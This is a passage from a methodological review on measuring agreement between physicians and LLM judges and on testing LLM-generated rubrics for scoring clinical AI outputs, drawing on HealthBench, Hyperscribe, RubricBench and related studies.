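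Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score to disagreement among physicians, which limits how well any grader can do. Han and Kim's results suggest that disagreement is only part of the explanation. They compared the majority vote of five newer models with the majority vote of physicians on 654 HealthBench judgements, leaving out ties. About 94% of HealthBench's cases have just two physician graders, so the physicians must have agreed on almost all the remaining judgements. The models' macro-F1 was still only 0.681. The models ran at low reasoning settings and might do better at higher ones, but much of their error occurred where physicians agreed.

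Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to find out where the variation in physicians' verdicts comes from by fitting a statistical model that divides it into three parts.

| Source of variation in "met" or "not met" | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, mostly specific to the case | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that consistently harsh or lenient physicians are a minor problem. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how much disagreement their cases produced. An organisation will therefore gain little by looking for exceptionally reliable clinicians.

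The 81.8% remainder, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as noise, combines disagreement between physicians with differences between answers, because their model has no term for the individual case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between those answers still counts toward the 81.8%. A rough estimate can separate the two. Two physicians judging the same case differed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11 (half of 0.22), or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for individual physicians leaves about 58 percentage points of real disagreement in the 81.8%. The other 23 or so points are differences between answers that physicians agreed on.

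Some disagreement between graders comes from unclear or missing information, which can be fixed. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where a separate group of physicians had marked the conversation as ambiguously phrased or missing context, against 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (2.55 times the odds). Where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as where nothing was uncertain. Clinicians should therefore see the full transcript, the patient's history and the note as it stood before the visit, because withholding these creates disagreement unrelated to clinical opinion. The benefit will be modest, though, as this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

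Nobody knows how much of the rest is inconsistency within a single physician, because no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read slides with atypical cells gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A hospital can measure this with little extra work by putting a few old cases back into each clinician's queue some weeks later. If a clinician's two rubrics for one case agree at a tau of 0.6, it would be unreasonable to expect higher agreement from a colleague or a model.

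### Two cohorts on the same answers

ClinConsensus instead provides a baseline for agreement between groups of physicians. Zheng and colleagues had two cohorts of Chinese physicians grade the same answers from 11 models to 250 cases, using 30 criteria per case, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. One cohort had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the other had 45, nearly all attending physicians. Despite the gap in seniority, macro-F1 between the cohorts averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the answers.

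Many of the worst disagreements concerned answers that were sensible but too general. In one case, a patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting. The cohorts' macro-F1 was 0.921 on one model's answer and 0.253 on another's. The second answer named the main dangers but left points such as emergency thresholds implicit, and the physicians split over whether general advice met criteria that called for specific instructions. Rubric writers can prevent some of these disagreements by stating whether a point must be explicit.

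The same data show why a baseline should record how many criteria clinicians mark as met, as well as how often they agree. GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, had an average macro-F1 of 0.759 with the two cohorts, almost the human level, but it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the cohorts marked 51.0% and 54.3%. On a 30-criterion rubric, GPT-5.1 would give an answer about 11 points, while physicians would give it 15 or 16. An organisation that requires a minimum score for deployment could therefore reject a system that its own clinicians would have passed.

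Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. They tested it on answers from models whose answers were not in its training data. Its agreement was 0.844 with one physician cohort and 0.808 with the other, both higher than the agreement between the cohorts. The model predicts physicians' verdicts well, but that does not make it a better judge of medicine than they are.

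### A grader tested on a fixed instrument

Some organisations score every output with the same questions instead of writing a rubric for each case. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM graders on one such instrument, the PDSQI-9, which rates summaries of patient records on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Seven physicians had already rated 200 summaries with it. The researchers used 160 of these to develop their prompts and kept the other 40 for testing.

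The best grader was OpenAI's o3-mini, given five worked examples. Its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with the physicians was 0.818, compared with 0.867 among the physicians themselves. The ICC measures how closely raters' scores move together, with 1 as perfect agreement. Each evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician needed roughly 10 minutes.

The two ICCs probably aren't directly comparable. Croxford and colleagues used a form of ICC that describes the reliability of averaged scores, which rises with the number of raters. Their 0.818 compares two sets of scores, the median of seven physicians and the median of seven runs of the model. If the 0.867 is of the same form, it describes the reliability of seven physicians' averaged scores. Undoing the averaging with the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.48 between one physician and another,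 and 0.69 between the model and the panel. A single physician would agree with such a panel at about 0.65 by the same arithmetic. The model thus agreed with the panel about as well as one physician would, which is still impressive, but well short of how well a second panel of seven would agree with it.

A substitution test gave a similar result. Croxford and colleagues replaced each physician with the model in turn and found no significant change in the group's ICC. This is a good test for any organisation with three or more clinicians per case, because it directly checks whether the model behaves like another member of the group. With only 40 summaries, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The model also tended to score leniently, typically matching the physicians' score or exceeding it by one point.

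A baseline has to come from the task being evaluated, because results from one task may not carry over fully to another. The ICC fell to 0.710 on summaries of patients' active problems drawn from a different hospital's records. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found much larger differences between case sets. On one set of diagnostic cases, the best commercial judge matched physicians' agreement with each other (82% for the judge, 77% for physicians). On another set, two of the leading judges agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time.

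### Why agreement among LLMs is no substitute

Clinicians' time makes up nearly all the cost of a baseline, so evaluators may want to have several LLMs score the same outputs instead and treat their agreement as a sign that the rubric is sound. Han and Kim tested a careful version of this idea in October 2026. Five LLM judges from three providers applied a rubric, and the researchers identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote those clauses to make them clearer, without access to any human ratings. The judges then scored new items with the revised rubric.

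On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for several raters. Their agreement with human experts did not improve (Kendall's tau was 0.501 before the rewriting and 0.494 after). On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement rose detectably, but this result is less informative because the rewriting changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the items.

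This is probably because an unclear clause has more than one reading, and a model that rewrites it has to pick one. If a model rewrote "gives an appropriate follow-up plan" as "states the date of the next appointment", five judges could agree perfectly in giving full marks to a note that omits the kidney test. No one could tell from their scores that the clinician had meant the test.

Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge how one sentence relates to another, a task for which many human labels exist. Measured by their errors, the 32 models were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. A standard formula shows how this can happen: k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) votes. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.48, that is 2.0, and even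 an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.48, or 2.1. The exact number may well differ for clinical text, but shared errors would limit a clinical panel in the same way.

Clinical studies show that LLMs resemble each other more than they resemble physicians. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 50 clinical decisions to 12 LLMs and 25 physicians. Pairs of LLMs chose the same action in 60% to 92% of the decisions, pairs of physicians in 38% to 82%, and LLM-physician pairs in 28% to 76%. Shared leanings are a particular danger because a vote among judges who have them won't remove them. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 items and too strict on one.

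Panels can still be worth using. In their review of LLM judges in health care, Li and colleagues found that panels were among the judges closest to human experts, including a panel of three models that reached 0.90 on questions about lung cancer care. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that its LLM jury came within one point of clinicians' ratings 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the quality rated, while clinicians came within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time. (This is a forgiving measure. On a five-point scale, a rater who always gave a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.)

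Other panels did worse than their best member. When Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini discuss the scores, the ICC fell from 0.818 to 0.768. In one example, the agent assigned to score harshly and the one assigned to score generously both gave a summary 5 out of 5 for organisation, so the panel did too. The physicians' median was 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave 3. In *SycoEval-EM*, one model labelled conversations as avoidance about as often as the clinicians did, but the other two never used that label and outvoted it every time.

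The researchers could tell the good panels from the bad ones only because clinicians had rated the same items. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among LLMs to find the ambiguous clauses, and a small set of human judgements to decide what each clause should mean.

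## Testing LLM-generated rubrics against the human baseline

In the first four versions of Hyperscribe, two clinicians' rubrics produced more similar rankings of the AI-written notes than a clinician's rubric and an LLM's did. In the last three, the rankings from LLM and clinician rubrics were about as similar as those from two clinicians' rubrics, or slightly more so. Shah and colleagues call this convergence and use it as their main evidence for using LLM-generated rubrics in routine testing. The result is useful, but their explanation of it is partly wrong, and it covers only rankings, so a model that ranks notes as clinicians do may still approve notes they would reject.

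### The convergence experiment

Each version of Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. Each case had three rubrics, two written by clinicians and one by o3, and the grader scored every note twice against each rubric. Sorting the ten notes by score gives one ranking per rubric. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two clinicians' rubrics is the human baseline for the case. Shah and colleagues compared it with the tau between the ranking from o3's rubric and the ranking from each clinician's. The table gives medians over all cases.

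| Version and main change | Median score | Middle half of scores | Clinician-clinician tau | Clinician-LLM tau | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting point | 84.0% | 54–90% | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.16 |
| 2. Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 51–90% | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50–90% | 0.57 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| 4. Detection by note section | 83.3% | 59–89% | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
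| 5. Newer models | 94.7% | 81–100% | 0.38 | 0.45 | +0.07 |
| 6. Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81–100% | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80–100% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The LLM's largest lead, 0.07 in version 5, amounts to fewer than two of the 45 pairs of notes, and the lead had disappeared by version 7. But a second measure favours the LLM in all three later versions. A note's rank differed by about 1.8 positions between a clinician's rubric and o3's, and by about 2.0 between two clinicians' rubrics.

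Shah and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. If tau varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for rankings of ten notes, each median has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.03. The margin rises to about 0.05 if cases from the same patient are so similar that each patient counts only once. The LLM's early deficits are well above both margins. Its lead in version 5 is probably real, but its lead in version 6 could be due to chance.

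The experiment does avoid the common mistake of comparing an LLM with an average of several humans but each human with only one other, because every tau compares one rubric with one other rubric. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five LLM judges scored how well answers to everyday questions in Indian languages met the task's requirements. The judges' scores correlated with individual human raters' at 0.418, below the 0.474 between one rater and another. Compared with the average of three raters, which is easier to match, the same judges reached 0.519 and seemed to beat the humans.

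### Ceiling compression

Ceiling compression is the bunching of scores near the maximum as a system improves. It lowers agreement on rankings even if the rubrics are as accurate as before. In this example, two clinicians' rubrics score four notes wrong by one to three points, and the errors are the same for an early version of a system as for a later one.

| Note | Early: true quality | Early: rubric A | Early: rubric B | Later: true quality | Later: rubric A | Later: rubric B |
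|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 53 | 48 | 92 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | 68 | 94 | 91 | 97 |
| 3 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 96 | 98 | 93 |
| 4 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 |

The early notes are 15 points apart, so three-point errors cannot reorder them, and tau is 1. The later notes are two points apart. The rubrics order three of the six pairs the same way and three differently, so tau falls to 0.

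Something like this happened to Hyperscribe. From version 5 onwards, the upper quartile was 100%, so at least a quarter of the scores were perfect. Separation margins, presumably the gaps between notes for the same case, shrank from 17–24 points to 8–9. The spread within each case is what matters for judging a tau, but the standard deviation covers all cases together, and it fell only from about 33 points to 28 because some notes still scored very badly.

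Perfect scores also create ties. A rubric that gives 100% to five of ten notes leaves 10 of the 45 pairs tied, and versions of tau differ in how they count ties. Shah and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

The ceiling comes partly from how the notes are scored. A note scores 100% by meeting every criterion, which is easier when the criteria are few or undemanding. The grader can also raise scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 LLM judges and found that their ratings were inflated and clustered near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. Harder criteria or a stricter grader would reveal some of the differences between good notes.

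### Whether the LLM's rubrics improved

Shah and colleagues argue that ceiling compression cannot be the whole explanation, because compression alone should have lowered clinician-LLM agreement too. Average clinician-clinician tau fell from 0.53 to 0.41, but average clinician-LLM tau rose from 0.38 to 0.44. They attribute the rise to "LLM rubric improvement".

They are right that simple compression would lower both figures. But the LLM's rubrics cannot have improved, because o3 wrote them only once, as the costs listed by Shah and colleagues confirm, and without seeing any of the notes they would be used to score. The clinicians' rubrics stayed the same too, and only the notes changed at version 5.

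About two-thirds of the shift in the LLM's favour came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. The remaining third came from higher clinician-LLM agreement, but this is less certain than it appears because that agreement had already reached 0.44 in version 3, within the later range of 0.42 to 0.46.

One possible explanation is that the clinicians' rubrics went out of date. The clinicians wrote their criteria after comparing several notes, and probably aimed some at the faults they found. If most of those notes came from early versions, newer models may no longer produce the same faults. Nearly every note would then meet those criteria, so they would no longer help to rank the notes. o3's criteria were not based on those faults, so they would have lost less of their usefulness. This would explain why clinicians agreed so well at first and less well later, though it is only a guess.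 An organisation could check by asking some clinicians to write rubrics before they see any output.

Shah and colleagues also suggest that LLM rubrics are most reliable as substitutes when scores are compressed, which is when organisations most want high-volume tests for subtle regressions. Relying on this is risky, because a system that gets worse will produce notes more like those of versions 1 to 4, for which the LLM's rubrics were clearly the poorer substitute. Any rubric would probably detect a collapse in quality, but a moderate decline could go unnoticed if it affects something that only the clinicians' criteria cover.

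Each tau compares notes from a single version, but evaluations are usually meant to compare versions. A more direct test would check whether the LLM's rubrics alone show the rise of 11 points at version 5. Shah and colleagues do not report scores separately for each kind of rubric, so it is unclear whether they would.

### How an LLM can agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other

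An LLM can agree with each of two clinicians more than they agree with each other and still be a worse author than either. The multiplication that showed why matching the human baseline is a low standard also shows how the LLM's agreement can be higher. It assumes a one-factor model, in which authors agree only through a single shared view of what makes a good note. If each clinician correlates at 0.65 with the shared view, two clinicians correlate with each other at 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. An LLM that correlates with the shared view at 0.70 correlates with each clinician at 0.70 × 0.65, or 0.46. These figures are close to the taus for version 6. Tau is a different kind of correlation, but converting it under standard assumptions still leaves the LLM slightly ahead. Applying the same arithmetic to the average taus for versions 1 to 4 gives correlations with the shared view of 0.72 for the clinicians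 and 0.53 for the LLM.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that agreement between human annotators does not limit how closely a machine can agree with one of them.

In the model, at a correlation of 0.65, the shared view accounts for only 42% of the variation in a clinician's ranking. Some of the other 58% is error, but some may be knowledge that the other clinician lacks.

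For the hypothetical lisinopril visit, suppose both clinicians write criteria for the new dose, completeness and repetition. One adds the kidney-function test, and the other adds a warning about dizziness. Their rubrics share three of five distinct criteria, or 60%. An LLM rubric with only the three common criteria shares three of four, or 75%, with each clinician's rubric. It overlaps more with each clinician's rubric than the two clinicians' rubrics overlap with each other because it omits the criteria that only one clinician wrote.

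The choice of cases can also make an LLM look better than the human baseline when it isn't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined LLM judges of software tasks. On summaries of code that human raters disputed, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human baseline by 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha. But when a held-out human took the judge's place, and the other raters' disagreement determined which summaries counted as disputed, the human had a similar lead of 0.39 to 0.48. An organisation that tests its LLM mainly on cases where two clinicians disagree will overstate the LLM's performance in the same way. Testing a third clinician's rubric exactly as the LLM's is tested would reveal the problem.

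The shared view is also that of one particular group. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels, one of experts and one of crowdworkers, that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.55 on average and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04, although each panel was internally consistent. A member of X Primary Care organised Hyperscribe's panel, but the cases also include oncology and psychiatry. Specialists in those fields might share a different view of what makes a good note, and the LLM might match it less well.

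### Unequal conditions

The clinicians and the LLM did not write their rubrics under the same conditions, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

- Only the clinicians' rubrics had to pass the best-worst test. If it removes poor rubrics, o3 did well to match the survivors.
- o3 wrote four to six criteria per rubric, while clinicians wrote anything from one to 15. A rubric with one or two criteria can produce only a coarse ranking with many ties. Two clinicians' rubrics can both be that short, which may have lowered the human baseline.
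- Both kinds of rubric had to include the criteria on completeness and repetition. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria whose results vary equally and independently. Two rubrics with only the mandatory pair in common would still correlate at 2/5, or 0.40, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.26. Much of the agreement in the table could therefore come from criteria that neither author chose.
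- All the rubrics concerned only how faithfully the note recorded the visit. This is probably favourable ground for an LLM, since the transcript contains most of the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that LLM judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on a rubric with checkable answers, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective ones. Rubrics about whether the treatment was right could give a less encouraging result.

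With five notes from each of two vendors, 25 of the 45 pairs of notes compare one vendor with the other. If two rubrics agreed only that one vendor's notes were better, and ordered each vendor's notes at random, their tau would average 25/45, or 0.56, about as high as any figure in the table. Clinicians chose notes from Anthropic's models as the best more often than notes from OpenAI's, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared preference for one vendor. Calculating tau separately within each vendor's notes would show how much.

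### Agreement on rankings and on levels

Suppose that two clinicians' rubrics and an LLM's score five notes, and that the organisation accepts a note at 90 or above.

| Note | Clinician A | Clinician B | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 91 | 100 |
| 2 | 88 | 86 | 95 |
| 3 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| 4 | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| 5 | 70 | 72 | 80 |

The LLM ranks the notes exactly as clinician A does (tau = 1). Its tau with clinician B is 0.8, the same as the tau between the two clinicians, so on rankings the LLM looks at least as good as another clinician. But its scores average about 7 points higher than either clinician's, and it accepts note 2, which both clinicians reject.

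Studies have also found that LLM judges can rank outputs as humans do but score them differently. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred the refined code in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge reported an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human did. With one rater and 20 pairs, the study cannot show which was wrong. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges. Of the 36 whose scores correlated with humans' at 0.80 or more, nine failed a second test that compared their kappa with humans to the kappa between humans.

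An LLM's scores can also be too close together. On health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the median LLM judge's scores had less than half the spread of the human scores. Training on human ratings widened the spread but barely improved the match with human judgements. This suggests treating errors in scale separately from errors in ranking. If an LLM's rubrics rank notes well but score them 7 points too high, an organisation can measure the excess on its calibration set and subtract it, but this kind of adjustment won't correct a wrong ranking.

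### Running the test

The test an organisation needs depends on how it will use the scores. In each case, the organisation adds one LLM-generated rubric to the two clinician-authored rubrics of the human baseline, and the same grader scores the same outputs with all three.

| Use of the scores | What to compare | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better output or version | Clinician-LLM tau with clinician-clinician tau, and the order in which each kind of rubric places the versions | Spread of scores within each case; share of tied pairs |
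| Stating how good the system is | Average difference in points, with and without its sign, for both pairings | Median, quartiles and standard deviation for each kind of rubric |
| Accepting or rejecting | Kappa or macro-F1 on the decisions, and the number of outputs that only the LLM's rubric accepts | Share of outputs that each kind of rubric accepts |

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) shows why score levels need to be reported separately from correlation, which doesn't reveal whether a judge scores too high. The better of its two judges had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings (95% interval 0.18 to 0.49). Its scores were off by 18.6 points on average and were 9.5 points too high overall.

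Accept-or-reject decisions need care when nearly everything passes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet their kappa was 0.14 because almost every answer was "yes". *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, addresses this by choosing validation items evenly across the score range. A hospital can do the same by adding notes from older versions of its system. However, a wider range of quality also raises correlations, so the hospital should also report results for the ordinary mix of notes.

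The organisation can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. This resamples patients with replacement, keeps all of each patient's cases together, and recalculates the difference between the LLM's agreement and the clinicians'. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. The organisation should decide beforehand how large a shortfall it can tolerate. If the limit is 0.05 in tau, an interval from −0.03 to +0.05 is good enough. An interval from −0.12 to +0.14 has the same midpoint but does not justify using the LLM, because there are too few cases to tell whether the shortfall is within the limit.

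*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal test for labels such as "accept" and "reject". It requires at least three human labels per item, so each case would need a third clinician's rubric. The test repeatedly resamples the items, replaces one of three human labels on each with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. By default the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so if clinicians' agreement is 0.50, the mixed panel's must not fall below 0.45. The clinicians can differ from case to case, which suits a hospital that rotates them. In simulations with 100 items, models that were more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because the margin is so wide that random labels can sometimes pass.

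Their test also has the weakness of the one-factor model. In the simulations, an LLM that followed the larger of two groups of annotators usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller group's view. If only one clinician in three asks for the kidney-function test, an LLM that never asks for it can pass. The organisation should therefore list every output that the LLM's rubric accepts and at least one clinician's rubric rejects, and have another clinician read them.

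## What LLM-generated criteria leave out or get wrong

An LLM-generated rubric that accepts an output a clinician would reject usually lacks a criterion the clinician considers essential, or contains one that rewards the wrong thing. Both faults can occur even when rankings agree as well as they did for the later versions of Hyperscribe. The most direct evidence on these faults comes from outside medicine, but several 2026 studies use HealthBench to look for them in medical rubrics.

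### A test that changes only the rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with an existing human judgment of which answer is better. The tasks cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, following instructions, and safety. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Most of the merged rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. LLM judges then picked the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written rubric.

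| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

On average, the judges' own rubrics raised their accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and human-written rubrics raised it by another 26. Random guessing would score 50%.

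Human evaluators also did worse with the generated criteria. On 100 of the pairs, they picked the better answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy as an evaluator fell from 83% to 54%. Changing the rubrics lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both, while replacing the human evaluators with Gemini lowered it by 7 to 9 points. A hospital that has clinicians grade notes against LLM-generated rubrics should not expect the clinicians to make up for what the rubrics lack.

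### How much of a human rubric the models recover

Zhang and colleagues also matched LLM-generated criteria against human ones. Five published methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best of them, CheckEval, wrote about 15 criteria per task. Against a human rubric of five criteria, that means recovering two or three and adding ten that are not in it. CheckEval starts from general criteria that people have chosen, which may explain its lead.

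Generating more rubrics hardly changed accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini went from four sampled rubrics per task to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics made no consistent difference either. But with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. The rubrics the models generate seem to omit the same requirements each time.

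Longer rubrics have limited value even when physicians write them. In the planted-error test by Farrow and colleagues, HealthBench rubrics with more criteria gave the original and altered answers the same score less often (a correlation of −0.31 with the number of criteria). But when they scored the two differently, they were less likely to give the correct one the higher score (−0.22). These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy was unrelated to length.

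### Criteria that reward the wrong answer

In one RubricBench task, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB and handles "all the cases", which is not realistic. Answer A offers a partial converter and claims it is complete. Answer B explains that full conversion is infeasible and offers code for a defined subset. The table shows how the main criteria apply to the two answers as Zhang and colleagues describe them.

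| Criterion | Author | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that handling every case is unrealistic | Human | Not met | Met |
| States what the code supports and what it excludes | Human | Not met | Met |
| Implements the stated subset | Human | Not met | Met |
| Handles all cases | Model | Met, on the answer's own claim | Not met |

B scores higher on the human rubric, and A scores higher on the generated one. The model had turned the user's mistaken premise into a requirement, so the honest answer failed because it did not accept that premise. The generated rubric also required a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user had requested.

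A second task is to calculate the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human-written rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The LLM-generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

The same mistake can occur in many ways with clinical notes. Suppose the hypothetical lisinopril visit took place by telephone and nobody measured the patient's blood pressure. A model might still write the criterion "Records today's blood pressure", because notes about hypertension usually include a reading. A note with an invented reading would then outscore one that correctly gives none. A clinician would more likely write "Does not give a blood pressure reading for this visit".

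With generated rubrics, the models did worst on RubricBench's 80 safety pairs, where the better answer is often a refusal. Their accuracy was 25% to 39%, depending on the model and method, compared with 89% to 95% with human-written rubrics. Scores that far below 50% mean the generated criteria tended to favour the wrong answer. When one prompt requested explicit content about a real person, the generated rubric rewarded detailed compliance and had no criterion for refusing.

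This result depends considerably on how the rubrics are generated. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark with a different procedure and found that Gemini 3 Flash's own rubrics reached 50% on the safety pairs, twice the model's lowest score in the original study. That is still no better than chance, but it suggests that better instructions could remove some of the worst errors.

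Generated criteria can also be strict about things that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues had another LLM rate how necessary and how rigid 732 generated and 574 human-written criteria were. It judged 17.9% of the generated criteria irrelevant, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. It also judged 12.8% of the generated criteria extremely rigid, such as demanding exact wording or formatting, compared with 7.7% of the human-written ones. In their survey, Chen and colleagues say the benchmark shows that generated rubrics concentrate on surface features like format and length. The ratings support a weaker claim, since most generated criteria were rated neither irrelevant nor extremely rigid.

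### Why the gap may be smaller in practice

Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident. They selected others because LLM judges had made at least two kinds of reasoning error on them. A benchmark built partly from LLMs' failures will exaggerate the difference between LLMs and people, so the 26-point gap is a poor estimate of the gap a hospital would find on ordinary cases.

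Generated rubrics can lower accuracy even when the better answer is easier to pick. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks with such pairs, and it averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it generated. They did not test human-written rubrics on these pairs, so the size of the gap between generated and human-written rubrics is unknown there.

Zhang and colleagues report "hallucination" rates of 54% to 76% for generated criteria, but they count any criterion without an equivalent in the human rubric as a hallucination, including sensible extra requirements and broader versions of human criteria. In the earlier example, where two clinicians each wrote four criteria and shared three, each clinician would have a hallucination rate of 25% when measured against the other's criteria. RubricBench's annotators wrote their first versions independently, so Zhang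 and colleagues could have calculated the equivalent rate for people, but they do not report it.

None of the tasks is specifically clinical, and the nine annotators were practitioners in the subjects covered and doctoral candidates in computer science and related fields. The benchmark is useful mainly for showing how generated criteria fail, and medical benchmarks are a better guide to how often they fail.

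### Recovering physicians' criteria

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up medical evidence before it writes a rubric. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B carries out every step. If a user asked whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, the system would work roughly as follows.

1. It turns the question into three to five searches, restricted to authoritative medical websites.
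2. It merges the results into one summary, resolves conflicts between sources, and picks out warnings, such as the risk to the kidneys.
3. It splits the summary into single facts.
4. It separately lists what this user needs from the answer, including information that is missing, such as whether the user has kidney disease.
5. It drafts weighted criteria from both lists.
6. It checks the draft against the lists, adds what is missing and deletes what neither list supports.

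A rubric takes about 43 seconds and 11,000 tokens. At the o3 prices in the Hyperscribe study, that would cost about 4 cents.

Chen, Maiga and colleagues tested the system on 254 HealthBench conversations and on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark with expert-written checklists. They measured coverage by splitting the experts' criteria into single requirements and having an LLM decide whether the generated rubric implied each one.

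They also ran a near-miss test on the HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 took a good reference answer and made one clinically important change, such as deleting a warning sign or adding false reassurance. A judge then scored both versions with each rubric.

| Source of the rubric | HealthBench criteria covered | LLMEval-Med criteria covered | Original scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | – | – | 18.5% | 78.7% |
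| One general rubric for every case | 4.2% | 10.2% | 27.8% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.3, one step | 6.3% | 13.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, one step | 40.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.3 with retrieval | 50.2% | 31.9% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

The full system covered about half of the physicians' requirements, and only about 29% of its own requirements had a counterpart in the physicians' rubrics. As with RubricBench, some of its unmatched requirements may be reasonable. HealthBench does not show how much a second physician's rubric would cover, so it is unclear how much of the half the system missed reflects ordinary disagreement between physicians.

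In the near-miss test, the altered answer never scored higher than the original under the full system's rubrics, but the two tied in 62% of pairs. Chen, Maiga and colleagues did not include physicians' rubrics in this test, so the result cannot show whether those would have caught more of the changes. In Farrow and colleagues' test, physicians' rubrics also often produced ties.

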